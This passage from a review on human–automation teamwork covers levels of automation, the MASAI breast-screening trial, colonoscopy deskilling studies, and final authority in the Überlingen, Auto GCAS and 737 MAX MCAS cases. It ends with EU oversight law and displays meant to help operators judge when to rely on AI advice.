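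Onnasch and colleagues' most influential finding is that recovery from failures suffers when automation goes beyond analysing information and starts choosing actions. In six experiments that compared designs on either side of this line, the degree of automation had a correlation of +0.68 with routine performance and −0.90 with recovery. The researchers suggest that people who choose actions themselves stay aware of the situation, so they recover better when the automation breaks down. They recommend keeping operators involved in choosing and carrying out actions wherever recovery is a serious concern.

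The −0.90 is weaker evidence than it looks. The published correlations imply that only two of the six experiments measured recovery. The same three researchers ran both, and two of them also worked on the meta-analysis. The explanation is plausible, but other laboratories need to test it.

*Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) reports an experiment in which pilots flew with different amounts of automation. With partial automation, a computer found and identified the target while the pilot controlled the release of the weapon. These pilots responded faster on a separate monitoring task than pilots with full automation, even though they had more to do. Both groups tracked better than pilots who did everything by hand.

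How much to automate depends on the burden of routine work and the harm from failures, so a designer can't decide it from these results alone. Suppose a ventilator that changes the settings itself saves the nurse two minutes an hour compared with one that only recommends them. If it fails once in 1,000 hours, it saves her about 33 hours between failures. The extra automation is worthwhile if her slower response to a failure does less harm than losing those 33 hours would, but not if a patient could easily die. A more reliable ventilator would save more time between failures but give her less practice in handling them.

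### Objections to levels of automation

Some researchers doubt that levels of automation are much use in design. David Kaber, who ran several of the experiments in the meta-analysis, was concerned that individual experiments gave inconsistent results. In a reply to him, Jamieson and Skraaning question whether such data can predict performance in a reasonably complex system. They argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and are essentially unpredictable. They would rather develop design principles from observations of complex work.

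The meta-analysis does little to answer them. Participants were students in all but four of the 18 experiments, and only three used experts in realistic simulations. Onnasch and colleagues found no sign that the trade-off differed for experts, but three experiments are too few to rule out a difference. Levels of automation also describe one operator and one machine, so they would not have helped anyone predict that the computerised procedures Roth and O'Hara studied would leave most of a nuclear control-room crew out of the loop.

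Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, defends the approach and argues that changes to the trade-off model can address some of Kaber's concerns. The disagreement matters less if designers use the stages as a checklist, because asking who chooses the action and who carries it out is useful even if nobody can predict the size of the effect.

### What a workable division requires

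Karen Feigh and Amy Pritchett, who study aviation systems, reviewed the research in 2014 and proposed five requirements for dividing work between people and machines:

1. Each member must be able to do every function it receives. A ventilator that can't detect a blocked tube shouldn't be responsible for noticing one.
2. Each member must be able to do all its functions together. A nurse may be able to handle any one of three alarms but not all three at once.
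3. The team must be able to carry out the division with a reasonable amount of teamwork.
4. The division must suit the way the work changes over time, including emergencies.
5. The division should result from deliberate design decisions. Giving the operator whatever the engineers couldn't automate doesn't meet this requirement.

Fitts's list deals mainly with the first of these. The teamwork requirement is easy to overlook because dividing the work creates tasks that nobody had before. If the ventilator controls the oxygen and the nurse controls the sedation, she has to tell it when she is about to sedate the patient, and the ventilator has to display how his breathing responds.

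Suppose a procedure has six steps. A nurse is better at steps 1, 3 and 5, and a ventilator is better at 2, 4 and 6. The one that is better at a step takes two minutes to do it, and the other takes four. Each handover takes a minute and a half.

| Division | Time on the steps | Handovers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each step goes to whoever is better at it | 12 minutes | 5 | 19.5 minutes |
| The nurse does steps 1 to 3 and the ventilator 4 to 6 | 16 minutes | 1 | 17.5 minutes |
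| The nurse does everything | 18 minutes | 0 | 18 minutes |

Giving each step to whichever member does it better is the slowest option here, but it would be the fastest if a handover took less than a minute. Better communication between the nurse and the ventilator could therefore save more time than making either of them faster at a step.

### Divisions that shift during the work

*What to Automate* (2013) attributes many of automation's unexpected harms to designers fixing its type and level in advance. The alternative is adaptive allocation, in which the division of work changes during the task. A ventilator could take over more of the work when the nurse is busy, when its confidence in its own choice is high, or when it estimates that she is unlikely to do the task well.

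Shifting work between the nurse and the ventilator according to her workload can give her help when she is busiest and needs it most. But she is then also least able to notice that the ventilator has taken something over. If she misses the change, both of them may adjust the oxygen, or neither may. The ventilator therefore needs to display clearly who is doing what, and it shouldn't switch back and forth whenever her workload rises or falls slightly.

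Under allocation by confidence, the machine handles the cases where its confidence is high and a person handles the rest. Suppose a ventilator has high confidence in 80% of its decisions and gets 98% of those right, but only 60% of the others. A nurse gets 90% of the high-confidence cases right and 80% of the others. Working alone, the nurse would be right 88% of the time and the ventilator 90.4%. If the nurse handles only the low-confidence cases, the two together are right 94.4% of the time.

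This advantage depends on the ventilator's confidence being a good guide to its accuracy. If its confidence were unrelated to how hard a case was, the same arrangement would be right 89.9% of the time, slightly less often than the ventilator alone. The advantage also depends on the nurse staying good at hard cases when she never sees easy ones. If her accuracy on hard cases fell from 80% to 60%, the team would do no better than the ventilator alone.

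In 1996, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy tested giving automated work back to people who had too little involvement in it, the reverse of automating tasks when workload is high. They used a flight simulation like the one in the earlier complacency experiments. One group did the automated monitoring task manually for ten minutes in the middle of the experiment. In another group, only people who had been monitoring poorly did so. When the automation resumed, both groups detected significantly more of its failures. A short period of manual work can therefore improve monitoring, at least for a while in a simulator.

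Assigning tasks according to an estimate of a person's ability is a use of artificial trust, and it could make the estimate come true. If a ventilator withholds difficult adjustments from a new nurse because she has little experience, she won't gain experience with them. A hospital might sensibly let her do some tasks under a colleague's supervision, even if the ventilator would do them better, so that she can learn to do them alone.

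### Breast screening in the MASAI trial

The MASAI trial tested a division of work that varies from case to case. In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women either to this procedure or to one in which an AI system's risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read the images.

In *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), an AI scored each examination from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of examinations at each score. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The AI also flagged the riskiest 1% of examinations, and the radiologists were told to recall these women for further tests unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.

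For risk scores of 8 and above, the AI marked suspicious areas on the image. These marks stayed hidden until the radiologist turned them on at the end of the reading, which made it harder to rely on them instead of examining the image. But the radiologist could see the risk score from the start, so the reading wasn't fully independent of the AI.

If a tenth of examinations get two readings and the rest get one, the average is 1.1 readings instead of 2, a reduction of 45%. The actual reduction was 44.2%. The table combines these results with the final ones, which Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Interval cancers are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years. The number of false alarms is the number of recalls minus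 the number of cancers detected at screening.

| | With AI | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity (share of these cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The radiologists found 76 more cancers with the AI, while making only 83 more recalls and doing far fewer readings. This is strong evidence because the trial was large, randomised and run in an ordinary screening programme.

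The result for interval cancers is less certain. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced "fewer missed cancer cases", and the number fell by 12%. But the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the fall could be due to chance. The trial did show that the rate was no more than 20% worse, the limit the researchers had set in advance.

The sensitivity figure also needs careful reading. Counting both kinds, doctors diagnosed 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the other. Random assignment should have produced two groups with nearly the same number of cancers, so the AI probably helped radiologists find many that would otherwise have been found later or never. Screening is meant to find dangerous cancers earlier, but sensitivity also counts finding a harmless cancer as a success, even though it leads to needless treatment.

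The types of cancer found are reassuring, because most of the additional cancers were invasive and the AI group had no increase in the lowest-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts, which are the most likely to be harmless. But Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

The trial tested the whole procedure, so it can't separate the effects of the scores, the marks and the instruction to recall the riskiest cases. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* compares three other trials that divided the reading differently.

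| Trial and division of work | Cancers found compared with usual practice |
|---|---|
| MASAI: the AI's score decides between one and two radiologists, with AI marks | 29% more |
| ScreenTrustCAD: the AI replaces one of two radiologists | 4% more |
| ScreenTrustCAD: the AI reads alone | 2% fewer |
| AI-STREAM: one radiologist reads with the AI's help instead of without it | 14% more |

The small differences in ScreenTrustCAD could be due to chance. The review advises against using its average of the three trials because the trials addressed different questions. The AI systems, countries and usual practices also differed, so the table doesn't prove that MASAI's division is the best. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes another arrangement from ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each case without seeing the AI's results, and the AI could send a case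 to their joint meeting even if neither had flagged it. This arrangement found more cancers than usual practice but didn't reduce the number of first readings.

In MASAI, a radiologist still looked at every image and decided whether to recall the woman. The AI analysed the images and influenced how much human attention each one got, so the design mostly stayed on the safer side of the boundary that Onnasch and colleagues described. But the trial only measured performance while the AI was working. It didn't test how radiologists would do if the AI failed, or if a hospital withdrew it after ten years. That question will become more important because many Swedish regions have already begun to introduce the method.

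### Loss of skill

Operators of automated systems often perform worse when they have to take over, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem. The two main causes are losing track of what the system is doing and losing manual skill. For example, a nurse may not know what a ventilator has been doing for the past hour, which a good display and a few minutes' warning could fix. She may also have forgotten how to set it by hand, which she would need practice to relearn.

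The best-known recent evidence on lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for growths in the bowel with a camera. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced an AI to highlight possible growths. The AI was on or off depending on the date. The study compared colonoscopies done without the AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

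Before doctors started using the AI, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients. After they started using it, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients examined without it. The rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

The study was observational, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists and the number of procedures in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. These patients may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't adjust for, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully. Detection also fell most at the centres that had started with the highest rates, as would happen if those rates had been high partly by luck.

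Even with the AI on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than before they had the AI. The difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors' performance may have declined and the AI only partly made up for it.

"Deskilling" may be the wrong word even if the AI caused the decline. The doctors had worked for 27.6 years on average, and they did nearly half their later colonoscopies without the AI. They can hardly have forgotten their skills in three months. They may instead have become used to waiting for the machine to highlight things. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less when they used such an AI.

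In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors before they used an AI, while they used it and after the researchers removed it. The table shows how often the doctors found a growth at least five millimetres across in 5,013 colonoscopies.

| | Before | With AI | After |
|---|---|---|---|
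| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group performed significantly better or worse after using the AI than before, so the study found no evidence that it had changed their skill. Some of the less experienced doctors did fewer than 30 colonoscopies in the last phase, so the study could have missed a modest change.

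The Polish and Norwegian results are compatible. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may last only while doctors still use the AI for some of their patients. The Norwegian study also excluded growths under five millimetres, whereas the Polish one counted adenomas of any size and found no change in the number of advanced ones. So doctors who get used to an AI may mainly miss small growths, which matter less.

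A Japanese study by Taishi Okumura and colleagues, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), found no decline either. Over three years at one centre where half the rooms had an AI, it compared 2,356 patients examined with the AI to 2,356 similar patients examined without it. In the rooms without the AI, doctors who had started with high detection rates kept improving, and the others stayed about the same. Doctors could have improved for other reasons over the three years, which might hide some loss of skill.

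A letter about that study, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), suggests that the AI draws doctors' attention to trivial growths at the expense of dangerous ones. In the study, doctors without the AI found significantly more large adenomas and more than twice as many invasive cancers. But the researchers had not assigned patients at random, and invasive cancers are usually hard to overlook, so the difference in cancers may mean that more of the patients in the rooms without the AI had cancer to begin with.

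Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which doctors would work with and without the AI in a random order. Such a trial could also show whether any decline comes from lack of practice or from less careful looking, which need different remedies. Regular sessions without the AI would keep doctors in practice, but the Polish doctors already had such sessions, and their detection rate fell in those sessions.

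## Who decides when the operator and the machine disagree

A weighted average can combine two estimates of the minutes left in an oxygen cylinder, but it doesn't work when two courses of action exclude each other. If a pilot gets an instruction to descend from a controller and an instruction to climb from a machine in the cockpit, averaging them would mean flying level, which may be the worst choice. One side needs final authority, the right to decide when the operator and the automation disagree.

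### Four rules

Designers and regulators can choose among four basic rules. Each rests on assumptions about who knows more, how much time there is and which mistake does more harm.

| Rule | Who knows more | Time | Costlier mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator always decides | The operator, once she has seen the machine's advice | Enough to think | A wrong action by the machine |
| The machine always decides | The machine, even in unusual cases | Too little for a person, or no contact with one | A wrong or late decision by a person |
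| The machine acts unless stopped | Usually the machine, but the operator can recognise exceptions | Enough to stop an action, but not to approve each one | Delay |
| The machine acts only when the person has not | The operator, until the last safe moment | Enough for an alert person, but not for one who is unconscious or confused | No action at all, though needless interventions also do harm |

Hobbs and Li (2023), in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, match the level of human control to the job. They think human approval suits decisions that are far apart in time, such as planning a trajectory. They prefer a supervisor who watches the machine act when people can't decide fast enough, and would let the machine act independently where regular contact with an operator is impossible.

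Suppose a ventilator can release pressure when its readings suggest that a patient's lung is about to be damaged. Out of 100 such readings, 90 are right and 10 come from a faulty sensor. The nurse always judges correctly if she reaches the bed in time, which she does for half of the correct readings and half of the faulty ones. If the ventilator needs her approval, 45 patients miss a release they needed. If it acts unless she stops it, nobody misses one, but five patients get a release they didn't need. Requiring approval is therefore better only if a needless release does more than nine times as much harm as a missed one.

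If the ventilator always decided, there would be ten needless releases instead of five. Letting it always decide would be better only if nurses also stopped many of the releases that patients needed. If the ventilator waits until the last safe moment, the nurse has time to treat the patient in her own way. If she hasn't acted by then, that is some evidence that she hasn't noticed the problem, although she may have decided to wait.

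### Überlingen and the duty to obey the machine

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) is cockpit equipment that works independently of ground controllers. It tracks nearby aircraft by their radio transponders and recalculates every second how soon each will be at its closest. It first warns the crew of traffic and then, if the danger persists, issues a "resolution advisory" to climb or descend. When both aircraft carry TCAS, the two units coordinate so that one advises a climb and the other a descent.

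On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner carrying 69 people and a Boeing 757 freighter with two pilots were converging at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. The table follows the timeline in *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigation agency.

| Seconds before the collision | What happened |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warned both crews of traffic |
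| 43 | The controller began telling the Tupolev's crew to descend quickly |
| 36 | As the Tupolev started down, TCAS advised it to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 33 | The Tupolev's copilot pointed out the advice to climb, and the pilot in command replied that the controller was guiding them down |
| 29 | The controller repeated his instruction |
| 22 | TCAS advised the Boeing to descend faster |
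| 13 | The Boeing's crew reported a TCAS descent, but the controller didn't hear it |
| 8 | TCAS advised the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 0 | The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, and all 71 people died |

The danger came from one crew obeying TCAS while the other obeyed the controller. Either source of advice would probably have prevented the collision if it had been the only one. If both crews had followed TCAS, one would have climbed and the other descended. If neither aircraft had carried it, the Boeing would have stayed at 36,000 feet and the Tupolev would have passed roughly 1,000 feet below.

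No one involved had all the information. The controller was working alone at two desks, with his radar in a reduced mode and his telephone lines out of order. He did not know about the TCAS advisories, because the equipment did not send them to the ground. He also told the Tupolev's crew that the other aircraft was ahead to their right, when it was to their left.

TCAS had no information about the controller's instruction or the crew's decision to follow it. It measured the Tupolev's descent but kept advising the crew to climb. The software could reverse its advice only if, among other conditions, the aircraft were already more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. These two were descending at almost the same height, so they did not meet that condition.

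The Tupolev's crew had studied TCAS in a classroom and practised on the ground, but never in a simulator. The BFU considered three reasons why the pilot in command might have obeyed the controller: he had high expectations of controllers, he doubted that TCAS entitled him to disregard their instructions, or he didn't know that the other aircraft would normally receive the opposite advice. It couldn't tell which applied. The third would have mattered most, because a pilot who understood the coordination would have taken the TCAS advice to climb as a sign that the Boeing was about to descend.

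The written rules didn't settle the question either. In its 1997 training guidance, ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, had already told pilots to follow the advisory in such a conflict (quoted in ICAO, 2022). But its operating procedures left pilots free to use their "best judgement and full authority". The Tupolev's manual prohibited manoeuvres against an advisory, but also described controllers' instructions as one of the most important means of avoiding collisions.

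The European rule, which Britain has kept as the CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, now explicitly requires pilots to follow an advisory even if a controller tells them to do something else, unless following it would endanger the aircraft. They must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. ICAO gives warnings of a stall, wind shear or nearby ground precedence over TCAS.

One reason for the rule is that TCAS updates faster and more accurately than a controller's radar, especially when an aircraft is climbing or descending fast, according to Eurocontrol's explanation reported by FlightGlobal. Coordination is at least as important, since each crew's safe course depends on what the other does. The BFU accepted in principle that the pilot should have the final decision, but noted that he has "no better basis for his decision than TCAS can give". In practice, then, the pilot does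 what TCAS instructs.

TCAS still has no information about the crew's intentions. According to EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025), it doesn't receive the autopilot's settings, so it can't detect that a fast-climbing aircraft is about to level off safely below another. Most advisories occur in the last 2,000 feet before an aircraft levels off. In more than two-thirds of European cases, the aircraft were still properly separated when the advisory came. Pilots have to obey these advisories too, because they can't reliably identify the unnecessary ones in time.

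Some pilots still respond wrongly or follow the controller instead. One remedy is to let the autopilot fly the advisory, so that the machine now acts unless the crew stops it. Airbus offers such a system and analysed more than 130,000 A350 and A380 flights. Crews left the autopilot on for 91% of the advisories they received. Airbus takes this as a sign of confidence, though the crews may simply have been following their training.

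### The F-16 that pulls itself up

A fighter pilot can lose consciousness in a hard turn, or lose track of which way is up, and fly a working aircraft into the ground. Older systems only warned the pilot, so they could not help one who was unconscious. The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control if the pilot has not acted. It rolls the wings level, pulls up at five times the force of gravity and then returns control to the pilot.

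The US Air Force began fitting the system to its F-16s in September 2014, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. By 2023 it had saved 13 pilots in 12 aircraft, by Hobbs and Li's count. Nobody can prove that all of them would have crashed without it, but most of them probably would have, because the system waits until after a pilot would normally have pulled up. The count leaves out needless interventions, so it can't show how often the system was wrong.

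*Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) describes three design principles for Auto GCAS, in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. Putting the system's purpose last makes sense because pilots could switch it off if it interrupted them often, and it would then save nobody.

To find out how long the machine should wait, the developers had pilots fly towards terrain and pull up when they reached the limit of their comfort. The pilots also rated their anxiety, to show whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they meant to. The developers use the term "nuisance budget" for the time between the earliest automatic recovery that pilots would not consider premature and the last one that would still clear the ground. If pilots would consider a recovery premature until 1.5 seconds before that last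 moment, the budget is 1.5 seconds. A recovery that starts within this time saves the pilot without annoying him.

Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots about their trust in the system. The most important influence was that it avoided false alarms. The pilots also valued its reliability in tests and its use of a manoeuvre they would have chosen themselves. Two arrows on the pilot's display move towards each other as the aircraft nears the point where the system will act, and pilots said this helped them anticipate its action.

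These were test pilots who had seen the system work many times, so ordinary pilots might have trusted it less. Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017), in *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, interviewed pilots who used it in regular service and found that they generally trusted it too, partly because it had saved lives. But both studies raise the possibility that the arrows change how pilots fly. A pilot who can see how much room is left may fly lower than before, and the system was not designed for that.

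Auto GCAS can't detect whether a pilot is unconscious, confused or flying low on purpose. It works without this information because its designers measured when alert pilots pull up and set it to act later than that. The pilot has only one manoeuvre to learn and can tell when it is about to happen. This one-way understanding does little harm because the system has one narrow task, in which a pilot's failure to act nearly always means the same thing.

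### What the 737 MAX's crews had not been told

The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. To counter this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which adjusted the horizontal tail to push the nose down. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that sensor failed, MCAS could push the nose down in ordinary flight.

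This happened on Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, and 346 people died in the two crashes. According to the 2019 final report by Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee, the Lion Air captain used the electric trim switches on his control wheel to bring the nose back up more than 20 times. Each time, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds after he stopped, because the sensor reading was still wrong. He then handed control to the first officer, who made smaller corrections, and the aircraft dived into the sea.

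Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the crew had no training on it. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the control column stopped the automatic trim from pushing the nose down, but it didn't stop MCAS. An alert should have shown that the aircraft's two sensors disagreed. On this aircraft it didn't work, because Boeing's software had linked it to an optional display that Lion Air hadn't bought.

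The pilots could have disabled MCAS with two switches that cut power to the trim motor. Boeing expected crews to recognise a known fault, in which the tail keeps moving by itself, and use the switches within seconds. But MCAS moved the tail in bursts, and the faulty sensor also set off stall, airspeed and altitude warnings. The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected activation in a simulator in 2012, and judged the result catastrophic. On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, another crew did use the switches, but they had help from a third pilot in the cockpit.

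After the first crash, Boeing and the US aviation regulator told crews about the switches. The Ethiopian pilots used them, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they couldn't turn the manual trim wheel against the force on the tail. The electric trim came back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. American and French investigators thought the crew's failure to reduce thrust had also contributed. Even so, knowing which switches to use was not enough if the pilots couldn't then control the tail.

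Boeing's stated philosophy was that pilots had final authority, and formally they did, since they could switch MCAS off. In practice, MCAS acted unless the pilots stopped it, and they didn't know it existed. MCAS also didn't account for what the captain was trying to do. A human copilot would have understood 20 corrections in the same direction as disagreement, but MCAS only waited five seconds after each one before acting again.

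Boeing's redesign compares both angle-of-attack sensors and disables MCAS when they disagree. The software now acts only once each time the angle becomes too high. It still has no model of the pilot's intentions, but it never moves the tail so far that the pilot can't counter it with the control column, even without having worked out what it is doing. Regulators also required simulator training.

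### Whether responsibility requires authority

A common argument for giving people the last word is that only they can bear responsibility. Charles Billings, who studied cockpit automation at NASA, argued in 1991 that pilots must remain in command of a flight because they are responsible for its safety. A machine can't answer to a bereaved family or be punished. It would also be unfair to hold a person responsible for an outcome she couldn't control.

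The same point about fairness leads to the main objection to giving the operator the last word. If a nurse has four seconds to overrule a ventilator, or doesn't know that it has changed the pressure, she has authority and responsibility in name only. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls an operator in this position a "moral crumple zone", because she absorbs the blame and protects the manufacturer the way a car's crumple zone absorbs the impact and protects the driver. Giving her the last word may then make it easier to blame someone for an accident without making accidents less likely.

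Billings's conditions partly answer this. He thought that pilots could command only if they were involved and informed and the automation was predictable. He also thought that people and machines each needed information about the other's intent. MCAS as first designed did not meet these conditions. His argument therefore supports changing the design when an operator lacks the time or knowledge to decide, and it doesn't justify blaming the operator in the meantime.

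People can also exercise authority in advance. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2022) describes autonomy as independent decision-making within limits that people have set and delegated. The engineers and officers who decided when Auto GCAS should act can answer for that decision, although none of them is in the cockpit. The argument from responsibility shows that some person must have authority over what the machine does, but not that this person must be the operator or must use that authority at the moment of danger.

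If authority moves to the machine, the operator's responsibility should shrink accordingly. Under the CAA's rule on advisories, once a pilot departs from a controller's instructions in order to follow TCAS, the controller is no longer responsible for separating that aircraft from others affected by its manoeuvre. But EUROCONTROL notes that the controller may not know this has happened until the pilot reports it. The pilot's position is less clear. He must obey the advisory, yet under the CAA's *SERA.3201 General* he remains responsible for taking the action that will "best avert collision". The two rules are compatible if obeying is nearly always the best action, but the pilot could still be blamed in the rare case where it isn't.

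### Legal duties of human oversight

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 contains some of the most detailed legal duties of human oversight. Article 14 covers high-risk systems, which include many used in recruitment and credit scoring as well as some AI in medical devices. Makers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse their output, and stop them. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

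The EU has postponed these duties, which were due to apply to most high-risk uses from 2 August 2026. They are now due to apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The Act excludes military systems and leaves aircraft mainly to aviation law, so Article 14 would not directly govern any of the three aviation cases.

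Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight in proportion to a system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which it is used. A person doesn't have to approve every action, so a ventilator that acts unless stopped could comply. It is less clear how the article would apply to a machine that has to act within a second, when a stop button is of little use. The maker would probably have to set limits in advance and provide a way to switch the function off beforehand.

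For AI systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two qualified people must generally verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. In Skitka's experiment, watching the instruments in pairs did not reduce errors. Separate checks may work better, but not if both people tend to accept whatever the system proposes.

Since May 2018, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation has restricted decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. Where the law allows such a decision because of a contract or the person's consent, that person can demand human intervention and contest the result. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's automated score can itself count as such a decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. A lender therefore can't assume it has avoided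 the rule just because an employee formally makes the final decision.

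## Helping operators judge when to rely on the machine

The right to overrule a machine helps operators only if they can tell when it is wrong. A respiratory therapist would warn a nurse when he was unsure or when she relied on him too much, but a self-adjusting ventilator gives neither warning unless a designer has found a way to provide an equivalent.

Researchers have tried many ways to help operators judge when to rely on a machine. A good one makes operators follow the machine more often when it is right and less often when it is wrong. Several that look successful only make operators follow it more, or less, regardless of whether it is right.

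### Reliability and confidence displays

The simplest substitute is to tell the operator how often the machine is right. *Mutually Adaptive Trust Calibration in Human-AI Teams* (De Visser, Momen and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which people supervised four drones, each with software that identified targets in its pictures. They could accept the software's answer or check the picture themselves. For some participants all four drones were always right, and for others one was right only 70% of the time. The researchers told half the participants how accurate each drone was.

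People who knew that one of their four drones was faulty gave more accurate answers than people who didn't, and they checked the faulty drone more than the others. But they also checked the other three drones more, and trusted them less, than people whose drones were all perfect. A nurse who hears that one of the ward's four ventilators has a bad sensor may waste time rechecking the other three. Checking improved most when the researchers combined the accuracy figures with training on realistic scenarios.

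An overall figure also hides the differences between patients, so designers can instead show the machine's confidence in each decision. In 2006 John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter published a simulator experiment with 30 pilots who used a decision aid to diagnose where ice was forming on the aircraft. Some pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability. Others also saw its confidence change as they flew, and they stalled less often and were more likely to reverse a response that wasn't working.

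Language models are often confident when they are wrong. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, had 192 people answer eight hard medical questions with the help of GPT-4o mini, whose answers were wrong half the time. One group saw no sign of the model's uncertainty. The others saw a score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the argument, or red shading on uncertain words.

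None of the displays made people significantly more accurate. People were right 65.7% of the time without a display and between 61.7% and 64.8% of the time with one. Shading the words raised agreement with the model from 67.4% to 73.0%, without making people noticeably better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. People who saw a score for each step clicked on 43% fewer links and did 28% fewer web searches. They seem to have replaced outside checks with the model's own estimate of its reliability.

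Another problem is that word shading measures uncertainty about the wording. If a model is equally likely to write "raise" or "increase", the display marks the word as 50% uncertain, although the advice is the same either way. The display doesn't mark a wrong dose that the model was sure to write. Stating uncertainty in plain words may work better. Villavicencio and colleagues cite research in which answers that began "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong advice, while an impersonal remark about uncertainty had a smaller effect.

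*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared three ways to help people judge when to rely on AI advice. The 400 participants first answered each question alone and then saw advice from GPT-4o. One method added a standing reminder to verify the advice, another highlighted uncertain words, and the third left out the final answer, so people had to work it out from the model's reasoning. The table shows what people did on logic questions from a law-school entrance test when the advice differed from their own answer.

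| Advice | Followed it when it was right | Kept their own answer when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 44% |
| With a reminder to verify | 71% | 56% |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 62% |
| With the final answer left out | 58% | 63% |

Highlighting words and leaving out the answer both made people significantly better at resisting wrong advice. Both also seem to have made people more likely to reject right advice, though that effect could be due to chance. If the estimates are accurate, highlighting improves people's choices only when the model is right in fewer than about 56% of disagreements. A remedy that works in tests with a weak model could therefore worsen people's choices with a strong one.

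The reminder was the only remedy that improved both columns. But one good result among a dozen comparisons is weak evidence, and none of the three remedies improved people's overall use of advice in a second task, guessing the number of beans in a jar. People may also stop noticing a reminder that never changes, as Bo and colleagues acknowledge. Leaving out the final answer added the most time. In the bean task, it nearly doubled the ratio of the time people spent on the advice to the time they had spent on their own first guess.

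### Goals, reasoning and forecasts

A nurse who sees a ventilator raise the pressure may want to know the machine's goal, the reason for the change and what should happen next. In 2014, Jessie Chen and her colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed a three-level model of transparency that covers these questions. At the first level, the machine shows its goals, current state and planned actions. The second level adds its reasoning, and the third adds its forecast of the result and how uncertain that forecast is.

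A ventilator at the third level might display that it is raising the pressure to keep the patient's oxygen saturation above 92%, that the lungs have stiffened since midnight, and that saturation should recover within ten minutes. The forecast is perhaps the most useful of these because the nurse can test it. If saturation is still falling after ten minutes, she knows something is wrong without needing to understand the machine's reasoning.

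In 2016 Joseph Mercado and colleagues tested the model with 30 people who directed several unmanned vehicles using plans from a software agent. The participants accepted more good plans and rejected more bad ones when the agent showed information from more of the model's levels, and the researchers found no increase in workload.

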